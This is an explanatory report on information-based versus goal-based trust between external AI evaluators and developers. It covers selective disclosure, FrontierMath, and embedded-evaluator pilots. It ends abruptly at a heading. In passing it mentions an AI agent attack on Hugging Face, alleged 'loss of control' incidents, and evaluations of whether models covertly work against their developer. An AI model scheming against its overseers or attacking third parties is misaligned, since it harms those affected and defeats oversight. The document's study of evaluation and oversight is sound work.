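# Trust Based on Information and Trust Based on Shared Goals between External Evaluators and AI Developers

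## What are the two kinds of trust, and what must evaluators take on trust?

An external evaluator of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person or body outside an AI company that assesses the company's models, its evidence about them or its practices. Evaluators include research organisations, auditors and government institutes. The company, or developer, trains the model, keeps it on its own computers and runs most of the tests on it. An evaluator therefore works largely from test results, logs, documents and statements that the developer supplies. It can check some of these, and has to decide whether to believe the developer about the rest.

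An evaluator may believe a developer on either of two grounds. Information-based trust means relying on another party because one knows enough to predict its conduct or judge its claims. An evaluator that has read a developer's test logs for three years has grounds for this kind of trust. Identification-based trust means relying on another party because one believes that it shares one's goals and values, as when an evaluator's staff believe that the developer's managers fear the same accidents as they do. The difference matters most when interests diverge, meaning that the developer gains from a belief or decision that the evaluator would not want if it knew the facts. For example, a developer that has promised its investors a spring release gains from a favourable safety report even if the report is wrong.

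### Trust as accepted vulnerability

People need trust wherever they use more information than they can gather and verify on their own, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out. Researchers have defined trust in many ways, but *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006), a review of work in psychology and management, found considerable agreement on two elements, positive expectations and a willingness to be vulnerable. The review quotes Denise Rousseau and colleagues, who define trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour.

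In the definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which much later research adopted, the trusting party accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other party. They wrote that trust must replace supervision in self-directed teams because managers cannot practically observe their employees. An evaluator that cannot watch a developer's engineers at work is in much the same position as those managers, except that it has no authority over the engineers.

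In an older definition, from 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch said that people trust when they act on an expectation even though they would lose more if it failed than they would gain if it held. This describes an evaluator's position rather well, because relying on data lets it finish its report somewhat sooner if the data is accurate, but may lead it to clear a dangerous model if the data is false. In the sociologist Carol Heimer's account, which Cook summarises, the amount of trust a situation requires depends on the nature of the uncertainty and how vulnerable the actor is. Better information reduces an evaluator's uncertainty, and the evaluator is more vulnerable the more its verdict depends on data it cannot confirm.

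### From deterrence to identification

The distinction between kinds of trust comes from research on business relationships. In 1992 Debra Shapiro, Blair Sheppard and Lisa Cheraskin published *Business on a Handshake*, a paper on why business partners keep their word. They distinguished three grounds for trust, which Lewicki and colleagues describe in their review.

Deterrence-based trust exists when someone would lose more by breaking their word, through lost business or retaliation, than they would gain in the short term. It therefore lasts only as long as the penalty outweighs the gain. Shapiro and her co-authors thought that business relationships begin with this kind of trust, and even begin "below zero", because each side is at first mainly concerned with protecting itself. Repeated dealings strengthen deterrence, as do dealings in several areas at once. So does what Shapiro's group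 called "reputation as hostage", meaning that a partner who cheats can expect the rest of the trade to hear of it.

Knowledge-based trust arises when one party understands another well enough to predict its behaviour. It grows through regular communication and a period of "courtship" in which each side learns about the other's reputation, reliability and integrity. Shapiro and her co-authors advised pairing it with deterrence, because a partner who knows a great deal about the other party can use that knowledge to do harm if nothing deters them. A developer that hesitates to open its records to an evaluator has the same worry. Unexpected behaviour undermines this form of trust.

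In identification-based trust, the deepest kind, one party has adopted the other's preferences as its own and makes decisions in the other's interest. This trust is thought to develop when the parties create joint products and goals, take a common name, work in the same place and share values, and to strengthen as they do more of these things. Evidence that the other side wanted something else all along would remove its basis. The philosopher Annette Baier, in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, described trust in general as easy to wound and hard to heal.

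Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker developed the typology in two chapters (1995 and 1996). They renamed deterrence-based trust "calculus-based" because a party also weighs the benefits of keeping a relationship going. They also turned the three grounds into stages. On their account, every working relationship starts with calculation. Many progress to knowledge as the parties see each other respond to different circumstances, and a few progress to identification, usually where the parties have developed strong positive feelings for each other. Lewicki and Bunker allowed that a relationship can also return to an earlier stage.

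Lewicki and colleagues list four reasons why trust in some relationships never develops beyond calculation. The parties may need nothing more, as with a customer and a dry cleaner. The law may constrain their dealings so tightly that little else matters, as with a client and a stockbroker. They may already know enough about each other to see that the relationship will not deepen. Or one of them may have broken the other's trust. Trust between evaluators and developers could plausibly stay at this stage for any of these reasons. An auditor under contract for a single test is like the dry cleaner's customer, and a government institute with statutory powers is like the stockbroker's client.

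All these authors use the term "knowledge-based". This report uses "information-based" instead because an evaluator learns about a developer mainly from data and documents, and less from acquaintance. The term is also slightly broader, since the management theorists wrote about predicting a person's behaviour, whereas an evaluator often wants to judge a particular claim, such as a reported failure rate.

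There is mixed evidence that calculation-based, knowledge-based and identification-based trust can be measured as separate kinds. In a 1998 study, Lewicki and Stevenson asked people to rate several relationships, including those with the person they trusted most and with a professional contact. The three kinds were statistically distinguishable, although they correlated moderately strongly. Identification scored highest for the most trusted person and calculation for the professional contact, while the results for knowledge were inconsistent. Three later studies by McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi supported knowledge and identification as separate constructs but did not support calculation as a coherent construct. In a June 2017 interview that Gillespie published as *Trust dynamics and repair*, Lewicki said that he and his colleagues had largely given up knowledge-based trust, because knowledge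 of the other party drives trust in it but is not a component of that trust. He kept identification-based trust, though he wanted a tighter definition. The typology is therefore safest to use as a list of reasons for trusting, which is enough for an evaluator that wants to know why it believes a developer.

Lewicki and colleagues restricted their review to relations between individuals and left wider applications to others. Some researchers have since extended the study of trust to organisations. Gulati and Sytch (2008) found that, among exchange partners, similar organisations turned a common history into trust more readily than dissimilar ones. In *Ecologies of Public Trust*, Samuel, Lucivero and colleagues (2021) applied all three of Lewicki and Bunker's kinds of trust to the British government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. They interviewed fifteen residents of the Isle of Wight, where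 the government was trying the app out. One resident expected the app to work badly because so many of the government's other efforts had gone wrong, which the researchers class as knowledge-based distrust. Another refused to install it because they saw it as a means of social control, which the researchers call identification-based mistrust. The resident who expected failure installed the app anyway, as did twelve others. Fifteen volunteers from one island cannot support general conclusions, but the interviews illustrate that people hold both kinds of attitude towards an institution, and that they may rely on a product while doubting its makers.

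### Predictable and untrustworthy

In describing Lewicki and Bunker's model, Lewicki and colleagues write that predictability enhances knowledge-based trust even when the predicted behaviour is bad. Their example is a friend who says "seven o'clock" but whom one has learned to expect at half past, which is enough to plan an evening around. This bears directly on relationships in which the parties' interests diverge.

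This is hard to reconcile with other claims by the same theorists. *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* (Lewicki and Bunker, 1996) adopts Boon and Holmes's definition of trust as involving confident positive expectations about another's *motives*, and cites Lewis and Weigert's view that trust is more than predictability. On that definition, one would not trust a party whose motives one knew to be bad, however regular its habits. Perhaps the fairest reading is that knowing someone's failings lets one rely on a corrected version of what they say, without thinking well of their reasons for saying it.

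If information-based trust required good motives, it would disappear whenever interests diverged, and an evaluator would have to find out what a developer wants before using anything the developer sent. If predictability is enough, an evaluator can work with a developer whose goals it does not share, provided it knows how the developer's statements differ from the facts.

That proviso is hard to meet, however. The unpunctual friend is always late by about the same amount, and the friend's arrival each evening shows whether the correction was right. Suppose instead that a developer always reports its best result on a test that a safe model passes in 90% of runs and an unsafe model in 20%. If the developer runs the test once and reports a pass, a safe model is 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to have produced that result. If it runs the test ten times and reports only a run that passed,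 the report is almost no evidence that the model is safe, because even an unsafe model has about an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. An evaluator that knows the developer's habit will not be misled, but it cannot work out the true pass rate from the report as one can correct seven o'clock to half past, so it needs the other nine results.

A good track record does not remove the difficulty either. Sotala (2014), in *Don't trust people, trust their components*, observes that a kept promise does not by itself reveal which combination of causes led the person to keep it. A friend may keep a promise because they value loyalty or because they are afraid of giving offence. Similarly, a developer may have reported accurately for years because it values accuracy, or because none of its results had yet threatened a release. Both explanations fit the same record, but they predict different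 behaviour the first time a result does threaten a release.

### Two bases, four situations

Information and shared goals can each be present without the other. The table gives an invented example for each combination.

| | Shared goals | Divergent interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Much information** | Developer and evaluator both want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer opens its weights, training records and complete test logs. | The developer wants to release before a competitor does. The evaluator has complete logs, can confirm the model version and can repeat the tests. |
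| **Little information** | Safety staff at the developer, who worry about the same risks as the evaluator, say that no serious incident has occurred. The evaluator sees no records. | The developer needs a favourable report by Friday. It sends a summary of good results for a version that it does not identify. |

When the evaluator and the developer share a worry about pathogens, the evaluator can base its trust on both information and shared goals, and mainly has to guard against honest error. In the race to release, it has only information. With the safety staff's assurance, it has only shared goals. The Friday summary gives it neither, so if it believes the summary, it must be relying on the developer's fear of penalties.

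An evaluator knows how much information it has about a developer, but it has to infer the developer's goals from conduct and conversation. With little information, it may have trouble telling sincere safety staff from a developer that merely talks as they do. Yip and Schweitzer (2015) note that Ponzi schemes, consumer fraud and internet scams all begin with someone building trust, and that academic research has largely neglected this side of trust. Developers who profess shared goals are not necessarily insincere.

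### What the evaluator cannot produce

An evaluator can produce some of its evidence itself by writing questions, putting them to a model and grading the answers. Black-box access, which only lets the evaluator query the model and see its outputs, is enough for this. The developer has to supply anything else the evaluator needs.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the resulting conflict in terms of sets. Let *I* be everything the developer knows, *P* the part of *I* that it wants to keep private, and *R* the part of *I* that the evaluator needs. A privacy problem exists whenever *P* and *R* overlap. The paper calls the problem mutual because evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that would lose their value if the developer trained a model on them. It uses "information" broadly to cover facts,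 knowledge of procedures, access to models and datasets, and assurances, including the assurance that what the developer has handed over is accurate and reliable.

Most basically, an evaluator needs to know which model it is testing. An evaluator that sends its questions to a developer's server does not see which version replies. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a system's commercial usefulness may conflict with its performance in evaluations, which gives a developer a reason to present one version to evaluators and sell another. The evaluator's results could then be correct but fail to describe the product. An arbitrary identifier for each version would reveal no trade secrets, they suggest, but it helps only if the evaluator has reason to believe it.

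Evaluators may also have to take on trust how the developer trained the model, including the data, the methods, and whether and how it carried out safety training. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an experiment in which researchers showed that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a set of commands for producing diagrams in typeset documents. The result looks less impressive given that people have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, where a developer could have collected them as training data. Without access to the training data, an outsider cannot tell whether a model worked something out or adapted an example it had already seen. Developers have reasons to withhold these details, since rivals could copy the methods, privacy law may restrict the data, and secrecy can protect a company against claims of copyright infringement.

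Evaluators may also want two kinds of access that only the developer can grant. White-box access lets them inspect a model's weights and internal activity. Access to a version of the model without safeguards lets them measure what it can do when it does not refuse.

The remaining items concern the developer's own conduct, which is even harder for an outsider to check. A developer may run many tests on a model before release and describe only some of them. Even if every reported result is true, the evaluator cannot tell from the report how many tests there were. Internal logs record what a model did during training and when employees used it, but they are stored on the developer's machines, and the developer can supply genuine extracts that are unrepresentative of the whole. If a model does something forbidden in a test inside the company, and the effects stay inside, the evaluator will hear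 of it only if the developer reports it. Internal use may be the hardest to see from outside, since staff can work with a model long before the public can, or with one that the company never releases. The evaluator can learn only from the developer how many people use the model, what permissions it has and who supervises it.

### Believing a datum and trusting a developer

Whether an evaluator trusts a developer depends on what the developer is being trusted to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* observes that trust generally has three terms: A trusts B to do X. Lewicki and colleagues likewise respond to the question of whether one trusts somebody by asking "to do what?" They also report a line of work that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that both can be high within one relationship. Their examples include Italian political journalists who cultivated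 politicians as sources but still verified what the politicians told them, and a farmer who leaves vegetables at the roadside for honest customers but bolts the cash box to the stand. Similarly, an evaluator might trust a developer to name the right model version but distrust its account of incidents.

Believing a single datum is also different from trusting the developer that supplied it. An evaluator believes a datum when it has reason to think that particular statement is true, and the reason may have nothing to do with the developer's character. For example, the evaluator may have repeated the test and obtained the same figure. It trusts the developer when it expects statements it has not checked, or could not check, to be accurate and complete. A developer acting in good faith can supply a false datum because its testing software is faulty. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided trustworthiness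 into ability, benevolence and integrity, and this developer lacks only ability. True data can also come from a developer acting in bad faith, which will readily supply them when they suit its purposes.

The distinction matters when a developer discloses selectively, reporting true results but leaving out the unfavourable ones. An evaluator could confirm every figure in such a report and still come away with a false picture of the model. Checking can verify a version number or a test score, at least in principle, but checking what the developer sent cannot show whether it left out other tests or incidents. For that, the evaluator needs either records that would reveal any gap or a well-founded expectation about how the developer behaves when it has something unwelcome to report.

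### Is reliance on checks really trust?

Many philosophers would object that an evaluator that checks everything does not trust the developer at all. Monitoring and constraining people can make it safer to rely on them, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some threshold, the more we do this, the less we trust them. Baier proposed distinguishing trust from mere reliance by how we react to failure. We can feel betrayed when trust fails, but only disappointed when mere reliance fails, as with an alarm clock. She argued that this is because when we trust people, we count on their goodwill rather than their habits or selfishness.

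Other philosophers draw no such line. On what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. The goodwill requirement is also contestable, since we seem able to trust strangers without assuming that they feel any. Management theorists are divided too. Rousseau and colleagues rejected deterrence as a starting point for trust because they regarded trust as a substitute for control. Lewicki later treated knowledge as a cause of trust rather than a form of it, which brings him close to the philosophers who object.

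Whether an evaluator trusts a developer or merely relies on it matters little for the verdict on a model, because a correct test score is equally useful either way. But the objection helps clarify what information-based trust can mean. If trust means accepting vulnerability, an evaluator that could verify everything would not be trusting the developer, because it would no longer be vulnerable to it. An evaluator therefore has information-based trust when it knows a good deal, but not everything, and accepts the remaining risk because of what it knows.

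The objection also affects what an evaluator may infer from a clean record. The encyclopedia discusses an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The case counts against Russell Hardin's theory that people are trustworthy when their interest in maintaining a relationship leads them to take account of the other party's interests. A developer that reports accurately because it expects to be caught otherwise is reliable in the same limited sense. An evaluator that has confirmed the developer's version numbers for years has learned how the developer behaves when someone is checking, but nobody outside the company was checking its internal incidents.

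## Can shared goals carry the trust between an evaluator and a developer?

Shared goals would help most with omissions, because an evaluator can rarely check whether a developer has left out a failed test or an internal incident. A developer that shared the evaluator's goals would report the failure unasked and say where else to look, which matters because an evaluator cannot request a log that it does not know exists. Whether an evaluator can rely on identification-based trust for this depends on how good its grounds are for believing that the developer shares its goals, and on whether the goals stay shared when a release is at stake.

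### Common fears and voluntary access

The leaders of some developers say they fear the same catastrophes as evaluators do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to bring independent evaluators into his company, as CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. Sam Altman, who runs the rival developer OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. OpenAI said it wanted outside assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", in a post that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes.

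Such statements are easy to make, but people have also moved between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like these share training and worries with the developers' safety staff, and they know what a developer's internal records look like. Shapiro and her co-authors expected identification to grow under several conditions, including shared values.

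Developers have also given evaluators access when no law required it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

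OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what cooperation can produce. OpenAI gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, early access to ChatGPT Agent so that its team could learn how the system was built. The team later found two vulnerabilities in the released product. They at first thought the product's other defences made these vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that succeeded about half the time. In a similar exercise at Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

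In both exercises, however, the developer wanted to know the answer. A company benefits from learning about a security hole it can fix, so its openness is weak evidence of how it would treat a finding that threatened a release.

A better argument for shared goals is that they may make developers more candid. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors its weaknesses. A risk it documented but did not address can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. A developer that expects an auditor to use every admission against it will probably answer through its lawyers, but it may speak more freely to people it believes want to fix the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that reviews of a developer's whole safety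 argument work best when reviewers and developers exchange repeated rounds of feedback. Evaluators want such conversations too. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Cooperation does not always make an evaluator compliant, either. After years of working with Anthropic, METR (2026) published its view that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is good evidence that a friendly evaluator can remain critical, but weaker evidence about the developer, because METR could criticise only the reasoning and data it saw.

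### Where the goals part

A developer has goals that an evaluator lacks. It wants revenue, a good reputation and a lead over its competitors, and each of these can depend on a release date. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the market pushes companies to release quickly and then rewards them for how much people use the product, while customers and investors cannot see what a company spends on safety. A developer that is open about its weaknesses is also at a disadvantage to a competitor that says little about its own. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer facing such a suit has a strong reason to be careful with its incident records, whether or not the allegations are true.

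Trade secrets cause conflict even where both sides agree about safety. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings, who said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Anthropic could take this precaution without doubting METR's intentions.

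Two parties can share a goal and still disagree about a decision, because they weigh the goal against different things. Suppose a developer could release a model in May or, after three more months of tests, in August, and that the earlier date would earn it an extra $500 million. An accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $10 billion before it went bankrupt. If skipping the tests raises the probability of an accident by two percentage points, the developer's expected loss rises by $200 million, which is less than it would gain by releasing in May. The total expected damage rises by $2 billion, so an evaluator that counts all of it would choose August, even if it treated the developer's extra revenue as a benefit to society. With these invented figures, the two disagree whenever skipping the tests adds between 0.5 and 5 percentage points of risk, although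 both sincerely want to avoid the accident.

Even a developer that counted all the damage might choose to release in May if it believed that a less careful competitor would otherwise release first. It would then share the evaluator's goals and differ only in its forecast. Even if the developer were sincere, the evaluator would still need to know how large the added risk was, and the developer would have a reason to present it as small.

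A change in Anthropic's safety policy shows that a shared goal does not guarantee that a developer will keep a particular commitment. In 2023 the company sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the current policy did not include everything the 2023 promise had covered. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. It later added that it had defined capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised were still missing. A company may have good reasons to revise an early policy, and this revision does not show that Anthropic had stopped caring about catastrophic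 risk. But an evaluator that expected Anthropic to keep the specific promise because they shared that concern would have been wrong.

An evaluator's closest contacts at a developer are usually safety staff, who do not decide when to release a model, so the evaluator may not share goals with the people who do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, that Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division and that OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions under commercial pressure. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Both had previously worked for evaluators, Balesni at the nonprofit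 Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an evaluator that trusted OpenAI because of these two men would have lost its reason to do so within a week.

### A bond that outsiders cannot use

Even if an evaluator's staff have known a developer's managers for ten years and are right to trust them, that trust is of little use to a regulator. When the evaluator shares a test log, the regulator can read it and reach its own conclusion. The regulator cannot check a judgment based on years of acquaintance in the same way, so it must decide whether to believe the evaluator.

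An evaluator's reputation can carry some trust along this chain, since a regulator that has seen it criticise several developers has reason to take its word. But the closeness that led the evaluator to trust a developer also gives outsiders a reason to discount its judgement, because people who like and agree with a company may be slow to suspect it. Many outsiders already distrust AI companies. A 2025 Pew survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite found that 59% of the American public, and 55% of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

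OpenAI and its assessors described their work as "collaborations" towards "stronger shared standards", language that for them expresses a common purpose. But the Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) picked out the word "shared" as perhaps the most telling sign that the assessors were not independent.

Government evaluators face the same difficulty. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that the US executive branch has every incentive to look for models that secretly favour their developer, but none to look for models that secretly favour the executive branch. The executive branch also awards contracts to the developers and controls their export licences. Dillingham and colleagues therefore want Congress to set up its own evaluator. They are writing about hidden loyalties in models, but the point applies more widely, because an official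 institute and a developer may share a goal that citizens do not. Verification gives people outside the relationship information they can use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "trust but verify", with legal protection for third-party evaluators and whistleblowers.

### The FrontierMath episode

An early dispute over a mathematics test showed what can happen when an evaluator relies on an understanding with a developer that outsiders do not know about. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard problems that mathematicians had written for it. Epoch did not publish the problems, to keep developers from training models on the answers. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model,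 o3, had solved about 25%.

Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Until then, neither the public nor many of the mathematicians had known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong pointed this out. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and that it had verbally agreed not to use them for training. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

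Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate. But readers lacked his reasons for believing this. They could not inspect a verbal agreement or observe what OpenAI did with the problems, and the late disclosure gave them a reason to doubt both parties.

Epoch responded mainly with measures that outsiders could use. It explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and said it was finalising a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much lower score on those 50 than on the rest would suggest that a model had learned from the solutions. Epoch also promised to tell contributors at the outset who was paying and who would have access. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and measured about 10%, which gave readers a result that did not depend on OpenAI's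 word. This did not prove the earlier figure false, since OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and might have used more computing power or another set of problems.

### Payment and control

Evaluators now try to protect their independence with rules, many of which concern money. METR says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges, however, that companies have given METR non-public access and computing credits, and it describes METR's early pre-release evaluations as informal pilots. Refusing fees removes one reason to please a developer, but evaluators still need access, which only the developer can grant.

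Other evaluators accept payment from developers. Anthropic will directly fund the work of the consultancy Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture plainly falls short of that standard. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets the criterion on financial dependence presumably depends on how much of its income comes from Anthropic. Concern about financial ties has some empirical support from another field. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported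 more truthfully when the audited firms could no longer choose and pay them.

AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, goes beyond payment to the conditions under which an evaluation takes place. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its requirements:

- enough technical access, meaning at least open-ended queries and ideally the model's internals
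- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

Evaluators often lack the first and third of these. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that evaluators frequently receive limited access, limited information and little time.

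AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues proposed PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), a framework for the arrangements behind an evaluation. It divides power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what to write. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access, including the terms for using them. An evaluator can have design authority without infrastructure authority. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a provider's computing credits as only partly the evaluator's own.

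The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. In the African projects, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority were at most partially independent. In a 2025 joint exercise, staff of Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but no document shows that Kenya ran any models. Twelve projects are a small sample, and the researchers worked from published documents, which may omit informal arrangements. Still, the distinction between design and infrastructure authority explains why rules on payment are not enough. An evaluator that accepts no money and writes its own questions may still hesitate to publish something that could jeopardize its access to the next model. Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can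 choose its targets without approval, publish without restriction, continue across model releases and test aggressively without risking its access. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for these freedoms can lose them when their interests diverge.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators in his company with access resembling an employee's, and Altman matched the pledge the same day. Later that month, their companies and several others signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

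The negotiations soon exposed differences. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles, including time for it to fix problems before publication. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. One Reuters source said Anthropic then became more flexible. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

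OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four pilots. Apollo Research would examine whether models could covertly work against their developer, and Transluce, another evaluator, would examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR would look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, would help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that the Goodfire arrangement looked much like contract work. The table compares the terms of four arrangements, as described by Reuters, thezvi and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

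| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
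| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Code, data and models relevant to four agreed claims, and staff whom OpenAI has authorised, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

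Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI could approve individual members of the research teams. According to thezvi, none of the four pilots would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

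Embedding clearly gives an evaluator more information. An evaluator that can read training records and ask engineers follow-up questions can discover a test that no report mentioned. How much more it learns depends on who chooses the material. METR's team at Anthropic can look for problems that nobody has pointed out to it, as long as they fall outside the excluded categories. Apollo's team can test four claims thoroughly but must take OpenAI's word for much else. Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Three researchers who investigated a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

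Identification also tends to grow when evaluators are embedded with a developer. They work in the developer's offices, and Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, which may bring out candid remarks that a formal request would not. But sharing an office can make an evaluator trust a developer more without making the developer more trustworthy. If the developer also selects which employees the evaluator talks to, the evaluator may get to know and like a few people but learn little about what the others think.

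Some of the rules guard against this. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* indicate that its protocols for the pilots provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Anthropic bars even METR researchers who work with it on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team with fewer outside colleagues to test its impressions on. Anthropic compares its approach to that of bank regulators, who station examiners inside large banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

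The publication terms determine whether outsiders benefit from what the evaluators learn. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule could keep an important remark out of a report, but it also makes OpenAI accountable for the private assurances it attests to. METR's right to dispute redactions at Anthropic similarly helps outsiders by letting them know that something relevant is missing, even if they cannot learn what.

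OpenAI and Anthropic can still decide whether to renew the arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second, longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. Each evaluator therefore has something to gain from staying on good terms with the company during its current assessment.

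## When is a report believable if its sender wants something else?

An evaluator that cannot count on shared goals needs some other reason to believe a developer. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, using models in which a sender has information and a receiver must act on what the sender reports. The sender wants the receiver to reach a more favourable conclusion than the facts support, and the receiver knows this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two groups. In one, the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses, so the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, the receiver can verify nothing, and the sender can lie without penalty.

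An evaluator may be able to check a developer's claim about a test result by repeating the test, but it can rarely check a claim that no serious incident has occurred inside the company.

### Claims that nobody can check

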